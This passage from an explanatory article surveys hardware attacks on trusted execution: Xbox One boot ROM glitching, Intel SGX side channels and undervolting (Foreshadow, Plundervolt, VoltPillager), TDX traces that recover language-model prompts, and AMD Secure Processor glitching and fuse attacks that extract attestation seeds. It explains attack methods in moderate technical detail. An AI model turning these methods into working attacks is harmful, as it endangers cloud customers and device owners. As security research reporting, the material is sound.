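An inspector can also check the console's flash storage, since Bliss, unlike the Switch's USB exploit, needs altered data there. The inspector can compare that data with Microsoft's original. Torus has designed a small board that switches the console between its original storage chip and a second one. This could leave Microsoft's data untouched, but the inspector would then find the extra board or signs that someone had removed it.

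### Twelve years without a public break

The design was arguably a success. Millions of people had the console at home, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM for more than 12 years. Commenters in the discussion that crtasm opened point out that Microsoft had stopped making it in 2020 and that its successor had been on sale for over five years. By then, piracy on the old console could do Microsoft little commercial harm. The attack also needed two precisely timed hardware faults, because there was no way in through software.

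However, twelve years is a poor measure of how hard the console was to break, because attackers had unusually little reason to try. Most of its games were also available on PCs, and Microsoft let owners run their own programs in an official developer mode. According to one commenter, a Microsoft developer said the mode was deliberately meant to separate hobbyists from pirates. Once Gaasedelen began, he needed about two years. He was new to glitching but already knew Xbox security well, and The CyberSec Guru says he used AI tools extensively to write emulators of the boot ROM and the hardware around it.

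The protection had also partly failed before 2026. An earlier public exploit, Collateral Damage, let people obtain decrypted games, although one of its developers does not consider it a proper hack of the console because it never reached the main operating system. The public record also covers only attacks that somebody chose to publish, and anyone who had broken the boot ROM for profit would have had good reason to keep it secret.

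The defences raised the effort needed for an attack from a few tries on the Xbox 360 to about two years of skilled work, followed by up to half an hour each time the console starts. That was enough for a games console, which has to resist piracy mainly while it is on sale. The same protection would be less reassuring in a device that has to enforce a restriction for as long as it works, because every affected console still running in 2026 became vulnerable at once and will remain so. Consoles with working glitch monitors may resist better, but Gaasedelen has no plans to attack them.

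## Intel SGX: side channels and undervolting

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) lets an application put its most sensitive code and data in an enclave. The film player PowerDVD, for example, used enclaves to keep Blu-ray decryption keys from the PC's owner. Most attacks on SGX come from software running on the same processor, so they don't need the cable or soldering iron used to start the attacks on the Switch and the Xbox One.

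### What SGX isolates

SGX relies on the processor, its microcode (the updatable instructions that control the chip's more complex operations), and a few small enclaves that Intel writes and signs. It treats everything else as potentially hostile, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer).

The operating system still manages the computer's memory, so it loads the enclave's pages and can move them out of protected memory when space runs short. But the processor keeps its own map of which page belongs to which enclave and checks each access against it, as *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) describes. If software outside the enclave reads a protected page, it gets a dummy value with every bit set to 1, and its writes have no effect.

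Like SEV-SNP, SGX encrypts data passing between the processor and the memory chips, the connection that WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attack. Inside the processor, the data is unencrypted in the caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, and only access checks protect it there.

### The attestation chain

While the operating system loads an enclave, the processor hashes the enclave's initial code and data and records a hash of the developer's public key. When a remote customer wants proof of what is running, the enclave gets a report containing both hashes from the processor and passes it to the Quoting Enclave, an enclave that Intel wrote. The Quoting Enclave checks that the report came from the same processor and signs the contents with the machine's attestation key. The customer forwards this signed statement, called a quote, to Intel's attestation service.

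The service checks the signature and returns a status. TRUSTED means the machine has the fixes for all known flaws. CONFIGURATION_NEEDED means the owner has left a risky feature switched on, and GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE means the machine lacks the update for a known vulnerability. The customer decides which statuses to accept.

Intel supplies the attestation key when the machine first sets up SGX. The Quoting Enclave encrypts it with a sealing key and stores it on the ordinary disk. The processor derives each enclave's sealing key from a master secret inside the chip and the enclave's identity. Someone who learns the Quoting Enclave's sealing key can therefore decrypt the attestation key.

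Intel also wanted to protect its customers' privacy, so it used a group signature scheme called EPID. The signature shows that a genuine Intel processor in a large group signed the quote, but not which one. AMD's SEV-SNP reports, by contrast, contain an identifier for the chip.

### How Foreshadow read an enclave's memory

Early side-channel attacks on SGX relied on weaknesses in the program inside the enclave. If the program read different addresses depending on a secret, an attacker could work out the secret by watching its memory accesses. Programmers can avoid this with constant-time code, whose branches and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) presented an attack that worked even on an enclave without any such weakness.

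Foreshadow exploits speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting on the next instructions before it has finished checking whether the current one is allowed. If the check fails, the processor discards the later instructions' results, but any data they brought into the cache stays there. Reading cached data is faster than reading other data, so an attacker can time reads to find out which address the discarded instructions used.

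An earlier attack called Meltdown had read the operating system's memory in this way. It failed against SGX because a forbidden read of an enclave returns the dummy value instead of causing an error, so the discarded instructions never received the real data. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019), Van Bulck and colleagues explain how their attack avoided the dummy value.

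A processor translates each address a program uses into a physical location, using tables that the operating system controls. The attacker marks the enclave's page as absent in these tables, which makes the processor prepare an error before it reaches the check that would substitute the dummy value. Meanwhile, its loading circuit has already used the physical location left in the table to search the L1 cache, the cache closest to the core. If the enclave's data is there, the instructions that follow receive the real byte.

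Those instructions use the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's memory and load its contents into the cache. The processor then cancels the instructions and reports the error. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte. The attacker can repeat this to read as much of the enclave as they want.

The attack works only on data in the L1 cache, but a malicious operating system can use an ordinary feature of SGX to put enclave data there. When the operating system brings an enclave page back into protected memory, the processor decrypts the whole page into the L1 cache. The operating system can trigger this at any time, without running the enclave. The basic attack worked without administrator rights. With those rights, the researchers could copy an enclave's entire memory and register contents at any point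 in its execution.

The researchers then attacked the Quoting Enclave. Intel's experts had written it to erase sensitive data as soon as possible, and nobody had found an obvious flaw in it. Foreshadow read the enclave's sealing key, which let the researchers decrypt the attestation key stored on the disk. They used that key to sign quotes for programs that were not in any enclave, and Intel's attestation service approved the quotes.

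An attacker with such a key can pose as a protected enclave and collect the secrets customers send it. Van Bulck and colleagues point out that, because EPID is anonymous, one stolen key can serve any number of fake machines until Intel revokes it. The attack needed only code running on an affected processor.

The original paper also says that Foreshadow exploits a bug in Intel's implementation and does not undermine the architecture of SGX. Anjuna, which sells software for managing enclaves, quotes this passage. The claim is true of the leak, which a corrected processor would not have, but the architecture determined how far the damage spread, because everyone's attestation depended on every processor keeping one enclave's memory secret. A year later the same researchers called the design brittle for this reason.

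### Repair by microcode and new keys

Van Bulck and colleagues reported the attack to Intel in January 2018. Intel found that the same flaw also let one virtual machine read another's data. Intel's microcode update cleared the L1 cache each time the processor left an enclave, but a second program on the same core could still read the cache while the enclave was running. Owners therefore also had to switch off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a core.

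Intel also had to deal with keys that attackers might already have copied. A security update to the microcode raises the processor's security version number, and the processor uses this number when it derives keys:

key = derive(master secret, enclave identity, version), where version ≤ current version

An updated processor can still derive the older keys, which it needs to read old files. A processor with old microcode cannot derive the newer keys, so an attacker cannot use an unpatched machine to obtain them. Intel then issues a new attestation key to the updated machine, and its attestation service reports machines that still use the old version as out of date. Intel calls this process TCB recovery, after the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure.

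Nintendo also changed its keys after Fusée Gelée, but hackers extracted the new ones because they still controlled the boot ROM. Intel's method is more likely to work because the microcode closes the leak before the processor derives new keys. It cannot protect secrets that have already leaked from enclaves, and it protects only customers who refuse attestation quotes from outdated machines.

### What SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall added

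In 2019 researchers began to extract data from small buffers that hold values on their way through the processor. A later attack, CacheOut, could push chosen data out of the cache and into one of these buffers. *SGAxe* (2020) used CacheOut to read the Quoting Enclave's sealing key and so obtain the attestation key, after fixes for Foreshadow had closed another route to it.

ÆPIC Leak (2022) exposed enclave data directly, without the attacker having to infer it from timing, so it was not strictly a side channel. Each core has an interrupt controller whose settings software accesses through a range of memory addresses. Misaligned reads from those addresses returned leftover data from a buffer between the caches, including data from enclaves. The leak covered 75 percent of the bytes in every second cache line, or about 37.5 percent of memory overall.

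Newer processors were also vulnerable. A table in the 2022 version of *SGX.Fail*, a survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues of attacks on SGX, shows that Foreshadow affected processor generations from 2015 to 2017. CacheOut also affected those from 2018 and 2019. ÆPIC Leak affected two generations from 2021 that neither of the other attacks affected.

Downfall (2023) leaked the contents of vector registers, which hold several values at once. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2024) note in the final version of *SGX.Fail* that the processor's built-in AES encryption instructions commonly use these registers. Programmers had adopted those instructions partly as a defence, because they do not read from tables in memory and so leave no revealing access pattern. Downfall still put AES keys at risk, as an earlier attack on the same registers had.

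Intel responded to this kind of leak with further microcode updates that cleared or restricted the affected part of the processor. Van Schaik and colleagues observe that Sanctum, an academic design, had proposed dividing up and clearing shared resources from the start. Intel did not do this in advance, so each new leak needed its own fix.

### How long services stayed exposed

A microcode update installed by the operating system can close a leak. On EPID systems, however, the processor derives its keys before the operating system starts, so the update comes too late to raise the security version or restore the TRUSTED status. For that, the owner needs a BIOS update from the motherboard maker. A faulty BIOS update can disable the machine, so makers have to test updates for each product, and many owners never install them.

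To measure the delay, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers. The updates contained about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first to fix one of six serious SGX vulnerabilities on a particular product. The median manufacturer took 52 days after a vulnerability was published to release fixes for half its products. HP was fastest at 25 days, and Lenovo slowest at 125. These figures understate the delay, because the researchers counted only products that eventually received a fix and could not measure when owners installed it.

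They then attacked two commercial services. Secret Network is a blockchain meant to keep its users' transactions private. Every participating computer needed SGX, and its enclave held a copy of the same 32-byte "consensus seed", from which the network derived its decryption keys. The seed had not changed since the network launched its private contracts in September 2020.

Intel disclosed the flaw behind ÆPIC Leak on 9 August 2022 but planned to complete TCB recovery only by 7 March 2023. Two months after the disclosure, affected machines still had TRUSTED status. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with an affected processor and joined the network, which required only a valid attestation. Proposing new blocks would have required a deposit of about $35,000.

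The network then sent their enclave the seed, which the enclave encrypted with a sealing key and stored on disk. ÆPIC Leak revealed only fragments of the data that AES derives from this key. But the derivation follows fixed rules, so the researchers could reconstruct the key from the fragments and decrypt the seed.

Anyone with the seed could decrypt the balances and transfer histories of every user since the launch. For ethical reasons, the researchers decrypted only their own transactions. They also extracted the server's attestation key, which they believe would have let an attacker run a fake node without SGX hardware.

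After their report, Intel brought the recovery date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines, but recovery for popular servers and desktops did not come until January 2023. Secret Network blocked vulnerable processors and later changed the seed. Anyone who had copied the old seed could still read the earlier transactions, and the blockchain would not show whether anyone had copied it.

PowerDVD was exposed for longer because its maker, CyberLink, chose to accept machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE. It presumably did so because few people will update a BIOS to watch a film. Van Schaik and colleagues could therefore use Foreshadow, by then about four years old, to extract an attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They took CyberLink's program out of its enclave, ran it as ordinary software and signed false quotes for it. CyberLink's server then sent it the secret keys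 for Ultra HD Blu-ray, which the researchers used to play an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

In this case, Intel's service had correctly reported that the machine was vulnerable. CyberLink ignored the warning because it would have lost customers by rejecting such machines.

Revoking stolen keys one by one would also have been difficult on a large scale. Because EPID signatures are anonymous, each attestation requires a separate check against every revoked key, so attestation slows as the list grows. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that an attacker who extracted and published keys from about 720,000 machines in one group could make each attestation in that group take about an hour, at roughly 5 milliseconds per revoked key. Nobody has carried out this attack, which they estimated would cost $36 million, or $50 a machine.

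### Side channels against TDX

Intel has dropped SGX from newer consumer processors, but side-channel attacks also work against TDX, its newer technology for servers. TDXRay (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) succeeded on all three Xeon processors tested, each from a different generation.

The tool uses TDX's functions for managing virtual machines to temporarily block a virtual machine's memory pages, which are 4 kilobytes or larger. When the machine tries to use a blocked page, the host learns from the resulting fault which page it needed. The tool then tests the cache to find out which 64-byte pieces of that page the machine used, unblocks the page and continues. Over time this produces a detailed trace of memory accesses, although the host never reads the encrypted data.

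The researchers used such a trace to recover prompts that users had sent to language models. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table and replaces it with a number. The place it reads in the table depends on the word, so the host can watch which places are read, match them to the public vocabulary and reconstruct the text. The lookup happens on the main processor, so encrypting the work on the graphics processor does not hide it.

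TDXRay is less powerful than Foreshadow, which could copy any secret in an enclave. The published TDXRay demonstrations did not include extracting an attestation key, and the attack would reveal nothing useful about a program that avoids secret-dependent memory accesses. Intel recommends this kind of defensive programming. The researchers built a tokenizer with the same access pattern for every input and found the loss of speed acceptable.

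The attack may also be detectable from inside the virtual machine, because it causes unusually many page faults and cache misses. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that the virtual machine could monitor its own performance counters for these. That would be an improvement for customers over Foreshadow, which could read an enclave while the enclave was not running and so could not detect the attack.

### Faults from a software voltage control

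The side channels broke confidentiality directly, and attestation only as a consequence. A second line of attack made the processor compute wrong results inside an enclave. It used a power-saving feature. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, give the relation between a processor's dynamic power use P, its clock frequency f and its supply voltage V:

P ∝ f × V²

At a constant clock speed, lowering the voltage by 10 percent reduces this power by 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. But lowering the voltage too far causes the same kind of error as a voltage glitch.

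Many Intel processors had an undocumented control that let software with administrator rights adjust the voltage. This was harmless on an ordinary computer, where an administrator already controls everything, but SGX is supposed to protect an enclave even from the administrator.

Murdock and colleagues lowered the voltage just before an enclave ran and restored it afterwards. They looked for the narrow range of voltages at which the computer kept working but some instructions gave wrong results. In one test, an enclave repeatedly multiplied the same two numbers until the lower voltage changed the answer. They could cause errors in multiplications but not additions, probably because signals take longer to pass through the multiplication circuits. All nine SGX processors they tested were vulnerable, although individual chips of the same model behaved differently.

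SGX's memory encryption could not detect the errors caused by undervolting because they occurred inside the processor, which then encrypted the wrong result. Rowhammer, an older software attack, instead flips bits in the memory chips, which causes SGX's integrity check to fail and the computer to halt.

A single wrong result can reveal a whole key. RSA, a widely used method for signatures and encryption, has a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, many programs do the secret calculation in two halves, one for each prime, and then combine them. If s is the signature on a message m and e is the public exponent, a correct signature satisfies sᵉ ≡ m (mod N). Suppose that a fault spoils only the half for q. The faulty signature s′ still satisfies the equation modulo p but not modulo q, so:

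p = gcd(s′ᵉ − m, N)

Anyone can calculate this greatest common divisor, and dividing N by p gives q. Murdock and colleagues recovered full RSA keys from enclaves this way, and AES keys by the kind of analysis that plutooo used on the Switch. It took a couple of minutes, according to TechCentral.ie's *Remote hackers can modify CPU voltage to steal secrets from Intel SGX*. They also used faults to make error-free programs access memory outside the enclave, and none of these attacks needed equipment or physical access.

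*V0LTpwn* describes the same kind of attack, in which privileged software lowers a core's voltage. The attack changed the results of computations inside enclaves on several processor revisions without crashing them. Both papers show that software alone could cause hardware faults in SGX.

### Intel's fix and a $30 way around it

Murdock and colleagues reported Plundervolt to Intel on 7 June 2019. Intel's fix, released late that year, combined BIOS updates that allowed the voltage control to be disabled at startup with a microcode update that included the control's state in attestation. If the control is still active, Intel's service returns CONFIGURATION_NEEDED.

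The second part of the fix proved necessary. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) found that two of its three test computers still allowed software to lower the voltage, even with the latest BIOS. Without the reported status, a remote customer cannot know how the owner has set the BIOS. The fix therefore worked well against software attacks, provided that customers checked the status.

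VoltPillager bypasses the software control and sends commands directly to the voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard that supplies the processor's power. The processor normally sends these commands over a small set of wires. They include a simple check for transmission errors but no cryptographic authentication, so the regulator accepts correctly formatted commands from any device on the wires. Chen and colleagues worked out the format and built a small circuit board to send commands.

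The board cost about $30 and needed only two connections to the motherboard. An earlier hardware attack on SGX, which recorded memory traffic, used a $170,000 analyser. The $30 excludes the researchers' time and a motherboard they ruined with a short circuit, but people who repeat the attack can use the researchers' published design.

With the board, Chen and colleagues reproduced Plundervolt's faults and extracted keys from two pieces of encryption software running in enclaves. They also found a new kind of fault, in which a write to memory arrived slightly late. On one of the three computers, they had disabled software undervolting and confirmed that it no longer worked, but the attack still succeeded.

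Chen and colleagues reported the attack to Intel on 13 March 2020. Intel replied on 5 May that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the issue further. Chen and colleagues objected that many researchers and companies assumed SGX did protect against such tampering. Microsoft, for example, advertised SGX in its cloud as protection against malicious insiders.

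On their website, Chen and colleagues say that neither a microcode update nor a new processor generation is likely to stop the attack. They recommend that programs repeat important calculations and compare the results. Van Schaik and colleagues think it highly unlikely that an attacker could disturb both calculations. The Xbox One attack, which needed two successful glitches during one boot, suggests that a patient attacker could still disturb both if nothing limits the number of attempts.

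### A setting and a voltage

VoltPillager exposed a limit of attestation besides stolen keys. After Foreshadow, a quote could be forged, but during a VoltPillager attack it can be genuine and accurate. The processor is real, has the latest microcode, and has software voltage control turned off. The attacker can still lower the voltage by sending commands from the circuit board. The quote records whether software voltage control is off, but it doesn't include a measurement of the voltage.

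Adding a voltage reading to the quote would help little. The attacker lowers the voltage only while a chosen calculation runs, so a reading taken when the processor produces the quote would probably be normal. The processor would need a sensor that measures its supply voltage continuously, and a way to either record a drop or halt when one occurs. The voltage monitors in the Xbox One's chip are an example.

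A remote customer might notice that the machine goes offline more often than it should. Chen and colleagues found that the processor froze if injected commands repeatedly collided with its own, and too low a voltage can also crash it. But servers crash for many reasons, and a careful attacker can practise on another computer first. Someone who opens the case has a better chance of finding the attack, because the extra board must stay connected to the motherboard while in use. Once the attacker removes the board, the remaining evidence may be two solder marks near the voltage regulator.

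## The AMD Secure Processor, from a voltage glitch to an extracted root secret

VoltPillager caused faults in code running inside an Intel enclave by sending its own commands to the voltage regulator. In 2021 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used the same method on the small processor that guards every protected virtual machine on an AMD server chip. They extracted the secrets from which that processor derives its attestation keys.

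### The processor that starts first

The AMD Secure Processor is a small ARM core with its own memory. It prepares the rest of the chip before it lets the main cores run. AMD introduced it in 2013 as the Platform Security Processor, and the Xbox One's main chip contains one. As Asad and colleagues describe, software on the main cores can only leave the secure processor a command in memory and wait for the result.

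The AMD Secure Processor's firmware sits on a flash chip on the motherboard, together with AMD's public key. At each start, the boot ROM loads the key from flash, hashes it and compares the result with a hash stored in the ROM. If they match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the bootloader, which later loads the firmware that manages virtual machines and signs attestation reports. An attacker who gets the boot ROM to accept a different public key can therefore replace all the code that loads afterward.

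### One comparison, one glitch

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, put their own public key on the flash chip, signed their own firmware with the matching private key, and used a voltage glitch to make the boot ROM accept the public key. To time the glitch without knowing the boot ROM's code, they recorded the traffic between the processor and the flash chip during a normal start, and again after changing a single bit of AMD's key. In the normal start, the traffic paused after the key had loaded and then resumed. With the altered key it never resumed, so the boot ROM had to be checking the key during the pause.

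They used the same traffic to time the glitch. Gaasedelen had to search for a usable timing signal on the Xbox One, but here the traffic to the flash chip provided one just before the target. They could also use it to check whether the glitch had worked. If the processor went on reading from flash, it had accepted the false key. Otherwise, the attack board reset the server and tried again.

The board cost about $30 and a device for rewriting the flash chip about $12, not counting the server. The setup made about 1,100 attempts an hour, limited by how often the motherboard allowed a reset. Once tuned, the attack succeeded in 0.197 percent of attempts on a first-generation Epyc processor (Zen 1), 0.173 percent on a Zen 2 model and 0.129 percent on a Zen 3 model. Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits ranging from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Averages calculated from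 the success rates alone would be about 28 and 42 minutes. The successes were unevenly spread over time, so neither set of averages gives a dependable upper limit on the wait, and the Zen 3 rate is based on only six successes.

The attack on AMD's servers needed only one wrong comparison, and finding the right timing and depth for the glitch took less than six hours on each chip. Gaasedelen needed about two years for the whole attack on the Xbox One, which used two glitches.

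Buhren and Krachenfels tested one processor from each of the three generations that supported AMD's protected virtual machines at the time, and concluded that all Epyc processors of those generations were susceptible. They reported the attack to AMD, which acknowledged it but made no official statement.

### Reading a customer's memory

AMD's firmware includes debugging commands that decrypt a virtual machine's memory, but only if the customer allowed debugging when launching the machine. On the Zen 2 system, Buhren and Krachenfels installed firmware that ignored the customer's choice. The fingerprint in an attestation report covers the customer's virtual machine and not this firmware, so the report still looked correct. The attacker has to glitch the server that runs the victim's machine, or move the machine to a server prepared in advance.

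An attacker with a copied attestation key never has to touch the victim's server. They can buy any suitable AMD processor, glitch it at home to extract its key, and use that key to sign false reports about other computers. For example, SEV-SNP lets a customer appoint a migration agent, a special virtual machine that moves the customer's other virtual machines between servers and can obtain the key that protects their memory during the move. With a forged report, an attacker can pass off a malicious agent as genuine. The attacker still needs access to the cloud company's management system to start the move.

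The researchers signed their paper's title with the keys to prove that they had them. Anyone can check the signatures against public keys from AMD's servers.

### The same glitch on laptops and in cars

On many laptops, the Secure Processor also runs a firmware TPM (trusted platform module), which stores keys. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on the TPM alone by default. The TPM keeps a running hash of the start-up software and releases the disk key only if the hash has the expected value. A thief who starts the laptop with different software should therefore not get the key.

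In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the glitch to extract a secret unique to the chip. They used this secret to compute the keys to the TPM's stored data, which is kept encrypted on the motherboard's flash chip. They could then read everything the TPM protected without meeting its conditions for access. They estimate that an attacker needs two to three hours of access to a laptop to defeat BitLocker's default mode. The glitch has to work only once per laptop, because afterwards the attacker only needs to read the flash chip again.

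Adding a PIN helps less than users might expect. After 32 wrong guesses, Windows has the TPM accept only one every ten minutes, so trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. An attacker with the TPM's contents can guess on another computer without that limit. Jacob and colleagues found that a BitLocker disk is then only as secure as its PIN. Less careful designs, such as the Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll, lose all protection because only the TPM checked the PIN.

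Also in 2023, Werling, Jacob and two other researchers described at the Black Hat security conference how they had used the glitch on the AMD processor in Tesla's infotainment computer. The attack let them run their own software on the computer and extract the key the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

### A different key for each firmware version

The first versions of AMD's technology gave each processor one permanent attestation key that nobody could revoke. In 2019 researchers copied these keys from first-generation Epyc processors by exploiting a firmware bug. AMD could fix the bug, but a patched processor still had the stolen key.

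With SEV-SNP, AMD therefore made the key depend on the firmware version and called it the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). Intel's key derivation for SGX has the same purpose, to make keys stolen from old software useless after an update. AMD achieves it with a hash chain, which starts from a root seed in the fuses. Versions run from 0 to 255, and the value for version v is:

value(v) = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

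Version 20's value takes 235 hashes and version 10's takes 245. Firmware at version 20 can therefore compute version 10's value by hashing its own value ten more times. Firmware at version 10 would have to reverse the hash function (SHA-384) ten times to get version 20's value, which is infeasible.

If version 10 has a flaw and an attacker steals its value, AMD can release version 20 and customers can reject reports from older versions. The attacker can still sign as version 10 or below, but not as version 20. The boot ROM does the hashing and then locks the root seed so that later firmware cannot read it.

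AMD wanted firmware to be able to compute older keys. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD needs time after an update to publish certificates for the new version, and that the processor can keep signing with the previous key until then.

The real derivation is somewhat longer. A processor's version has separate numbers for the bootloader, the virtual machine firmware, the microcode and other parts. Each number has its own chain, and an extra hash turns the end of one chain into the start of the next. The boot ROM also gives version 20 of the bootloader the chain value for version 19, so that it can compute older keys. It passes on version 20's value only after the extra hash.

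The scheme does not protect a processor whose root seed has leaked, since hashing the seed the right number of times yields the value for any version. It also depends on the version number being true. That number is a label in the firmware file, and AMD's signature ties it to the contents. After the glitch, attackers can sign their own firmware and label it version 255. The boot ROM then applies no hashes for the version and provides a value as useful as the root seed. Buhren and Krachenfels did this on their Zen 3 processor and derived its keys for every possible version.

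A proposed fix would derive the key from a hash of the firmware's contents instead of its version number. An attacker's program would then receive a secret that matched no genuine firmware. But every harmless update would also change the key, and updated firmware could no longer sign with an older key.

### The root seed by software alone

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained the root seed of an Epyc 7413, a Zen 3 model from the series code-named Milan, without glitching the processor. Their attacker has administrator control of the server and can rewrite its flash chip through the remote management controller, without opening the case.

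They first had to run their own code on the Secure Processor, which they did with an attack they call MilanLaunchy. Milan's firmware can be encrypted, and AMD's signature covers the encrypted file, not the decrypted program. An attacker can therefore change the program by changing the decryption key, without touching the signed file. The boot ROM checks this key, but with a symmetric method, so anyone who has the secret used for checking can also forge a key that passes, as with the Switch's TSEC. Every Milan processor uses the same secret, so extracting it from one is enough to forge keys for all of them.

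Decrypting the firmware with a wrong key produces random bytes, but an attacker can try keys until the first four bytes form an instruction to jump to another place in memory. This takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, tries, which a computer finishes in minutes. Controlling two instructions would take about 2⁶⁴ tries, which is impractical. A single jump is enough because the boot ROM does not clear its memory after rejecting a program, so the attacker's code can already be there. Fusée Gelée also depended on unverified data that a boot ROM had left in memory.

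AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's version number. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes a "legacy attack" that is not possible on newer firmware. However, the boot ROM still accepts the old firmware, and an attacker who controls the flash chip can reinstall it at any time. At this stage, the hash chain still limited code running on the old firmware to the value for the lowest version, so customers who required a newer version would have rejected its reports.

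Shen and Qin bypassed the chain with a second attack, BadFuse. After the boot ROM reads the root seed from the fuses, it closes a hardware latch that blocks further reads until the power goes off. Attempts to read the seed after that returned only zeros. But a separate circuit burns fuses, which motherboard makers need to record their own settings, and AMD had not stopped firmware from using that circuit on the fuses that hold secrets.

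The researchers found two ways to read secrets from the chip by burning its fuses. The Milan boot ROM has an undocumented option to trust a different public key if the fuses contain that key's hash. By burning in the hash of their own key, they could sign firmware labelled version 255, as the Berlin researchers had done after a glitch. Alternatively, they could burn one bit of the seed at a time and restart. Burning changes a 0 to a 1 and leaves a 1 as it is, so the attestation key would change only if the bit had been 0. AMD had designed an integrity check for the seed that could have stopped this, but left it switched off.

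In an appendix, Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply of 29 April 2026. It says an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. This reason is weak because AMD's 2021 measures worked by ensuring that old firmware could not produce new keys, and BadFuse removes that limit. An attacker can also keep a copy of the old firmware despite the update.

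### Which generations are affected

The published results cover the following processors:

| Epyc generation | Glitch with physical access | Root seed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 (Naples) | Yes, one model | No versioned key to extract |
| Zen 2 (Rome) | Yes, one model | No versioned key to extract |
| Zen 3 (Milan) | Yes, one model | Yes, one model |
| Zen 4 and Zen 5 | On sale only after the 2021 tests | Decryption flaw absent, fuses not tested |

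On Zen 4 and Zen 5, the processor also compares a hash of the decrypted firmware with a value in the signed part of the file, so MilanLaunchy fails. Shen and Qin did not test whether those generations protect their fuses against writing. If the fuses are unprotected, another way of running code on the Secure Processor might be enough to extract the seed.

The physical attack that AMD fixed in late 2025 and described publicly in August 2026 could potentially let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor in generations from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD credits Shen with reporting it and mentions no extracted keys. AMD's Milan update didn't change the bootloader's version number, so customers have to check a separate bit of the attestation report for the fix.

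MilanLaunchy also affects some Threadripper PRO workstation processors, which share Milan's boot ROM but have no versioned key. A dishonest supplier could install altered firmware on one and sell a computer that starts normally. AMD advises owners to prevent unauthorised changes to the flash chip.

### From physical access to remote access

AMD excludes voltage glitching from its threat model because it requires physical access. The software attack obtained the same secret seed through control of the hypervisor and the firmware storage, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. Customers could therefore infer little about the seed's safety from AMD's exclusion of glitching. The glitching attack had shown in 2021 that an attacker with this one secret could defeat the whole versioning scheme, and five years later a different team found another way to get the secret. The software attack is also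 easier to repeat, because Shen and Qin published their code and an attacker needs no extra hardware.

Each attack yields the keys of a single processor, but an attacker can use them to sign reports for any number of fake machines. Because AMD's reports normally identify the chip, a customer could become suspicious if one chip seemed to be in several places, or could accept only chips on a list from the cloud company. The list doesn't help if the customer suspects the company itself, because the company can extract the seed from a chip on the list. Some cloud companies also use an alternative AMD key that leaves the chip's identifier out of the report.

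AMD cannot repair the boot ROM in Milan processors, but it can revoke a chip's certificates once it knows someone has stolen the seed. A customer who cannot rely on AMD finding out would have to reject the whole generation, because an attacker who can sign as any firmware version can also meet a requirement for recent firmware.

For later processors, Buhren and Krachenfels suggest voltage monitors like those in smartcards, and mention an Nvidia patent for a circuit in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other's supply voltage. They caution that a monitor may miss some shapes of glitch and that electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without tampering with the power supply. AMD has added a start-up check against BadRAM, an attack that makes a memory module report a false size and is also outside AMD's threat model.

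### What an inspector could find

An owner who uses the glitch to run altered firmware must repeat it at every start, so the attack board stays in the server. The board fits inside the case, but an inspector who opens the case could find it, along with wires to the voltage regulator and a foreign public key on the flash chip. The server would also take unusually long to start. An owner who only wants the keys can remove the board and wires after one successful glitch and restore the flash chip, leaving solder marks at most.

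BadFuse needs no soldering, but it changes the silicon permanently. If the attacker recovered the seed bit by bit, every 0 in it has become a 1. The processor then derives different keys, and reports signed with them should no longer match AMD's certificates. An inspector could install AMD's own firmware, restart the server and request a report. If the report failed verification, that would be strong evidence of tampering or damage.

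A processor with a custom public key in its fuses should likewise refuse AMD's firmware. That test may be easier to defeat, because the fuse map that Shen and Qin recovered includes bits for revoking a custom key. If those bits work as their name suggests, an attacker could burn them afterwards and the processor would start normally again, although the extra burned fuses would remain. Both tests are inferences from how the fuses work, and the paper does not describe trying either.

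A remote customer cannot run these tests. The attacker holds the original seed and can use it to sign reports that pass every cryptographic check, whatever has happened to the processor it came from. That processor may never have been in the data centre, in which case an inspector there would find no altered chip.

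## Devices placed between processor and memory

The attacks on AMD's Secure Processor extracted secrets from the chip itself. An attacker can instead target the connection between the processor and the memory modules, which carries a protected program's data in encrypted form. Server memory modules plug into slots, so an attacker can insert an interposer between a module and its slot without soldering to the motherboard.

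Between 2024 and 2026, researchers broke attestation on Intel and AMD servers with memory hardware that cost from $10 to about $1,000. The attacks worked because both companies' servers use a kind of memory encryption that is weaker than the kind in Intel's first enclaves but can protect far more memory.

### What servers gave up

Intel's first enclaves, on PC processors, protected their memory in three ways. The processor encrypted each block of data, attached an authentication tag that exposed any change, and kept a version number that changed with every write. The version number provided freshness, the assurance that a read returns the latest value and not an older one. It also entered into the encryption, so the same data looked different each time the processor wrote it:

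ciphertext = E(key, address, version, data)

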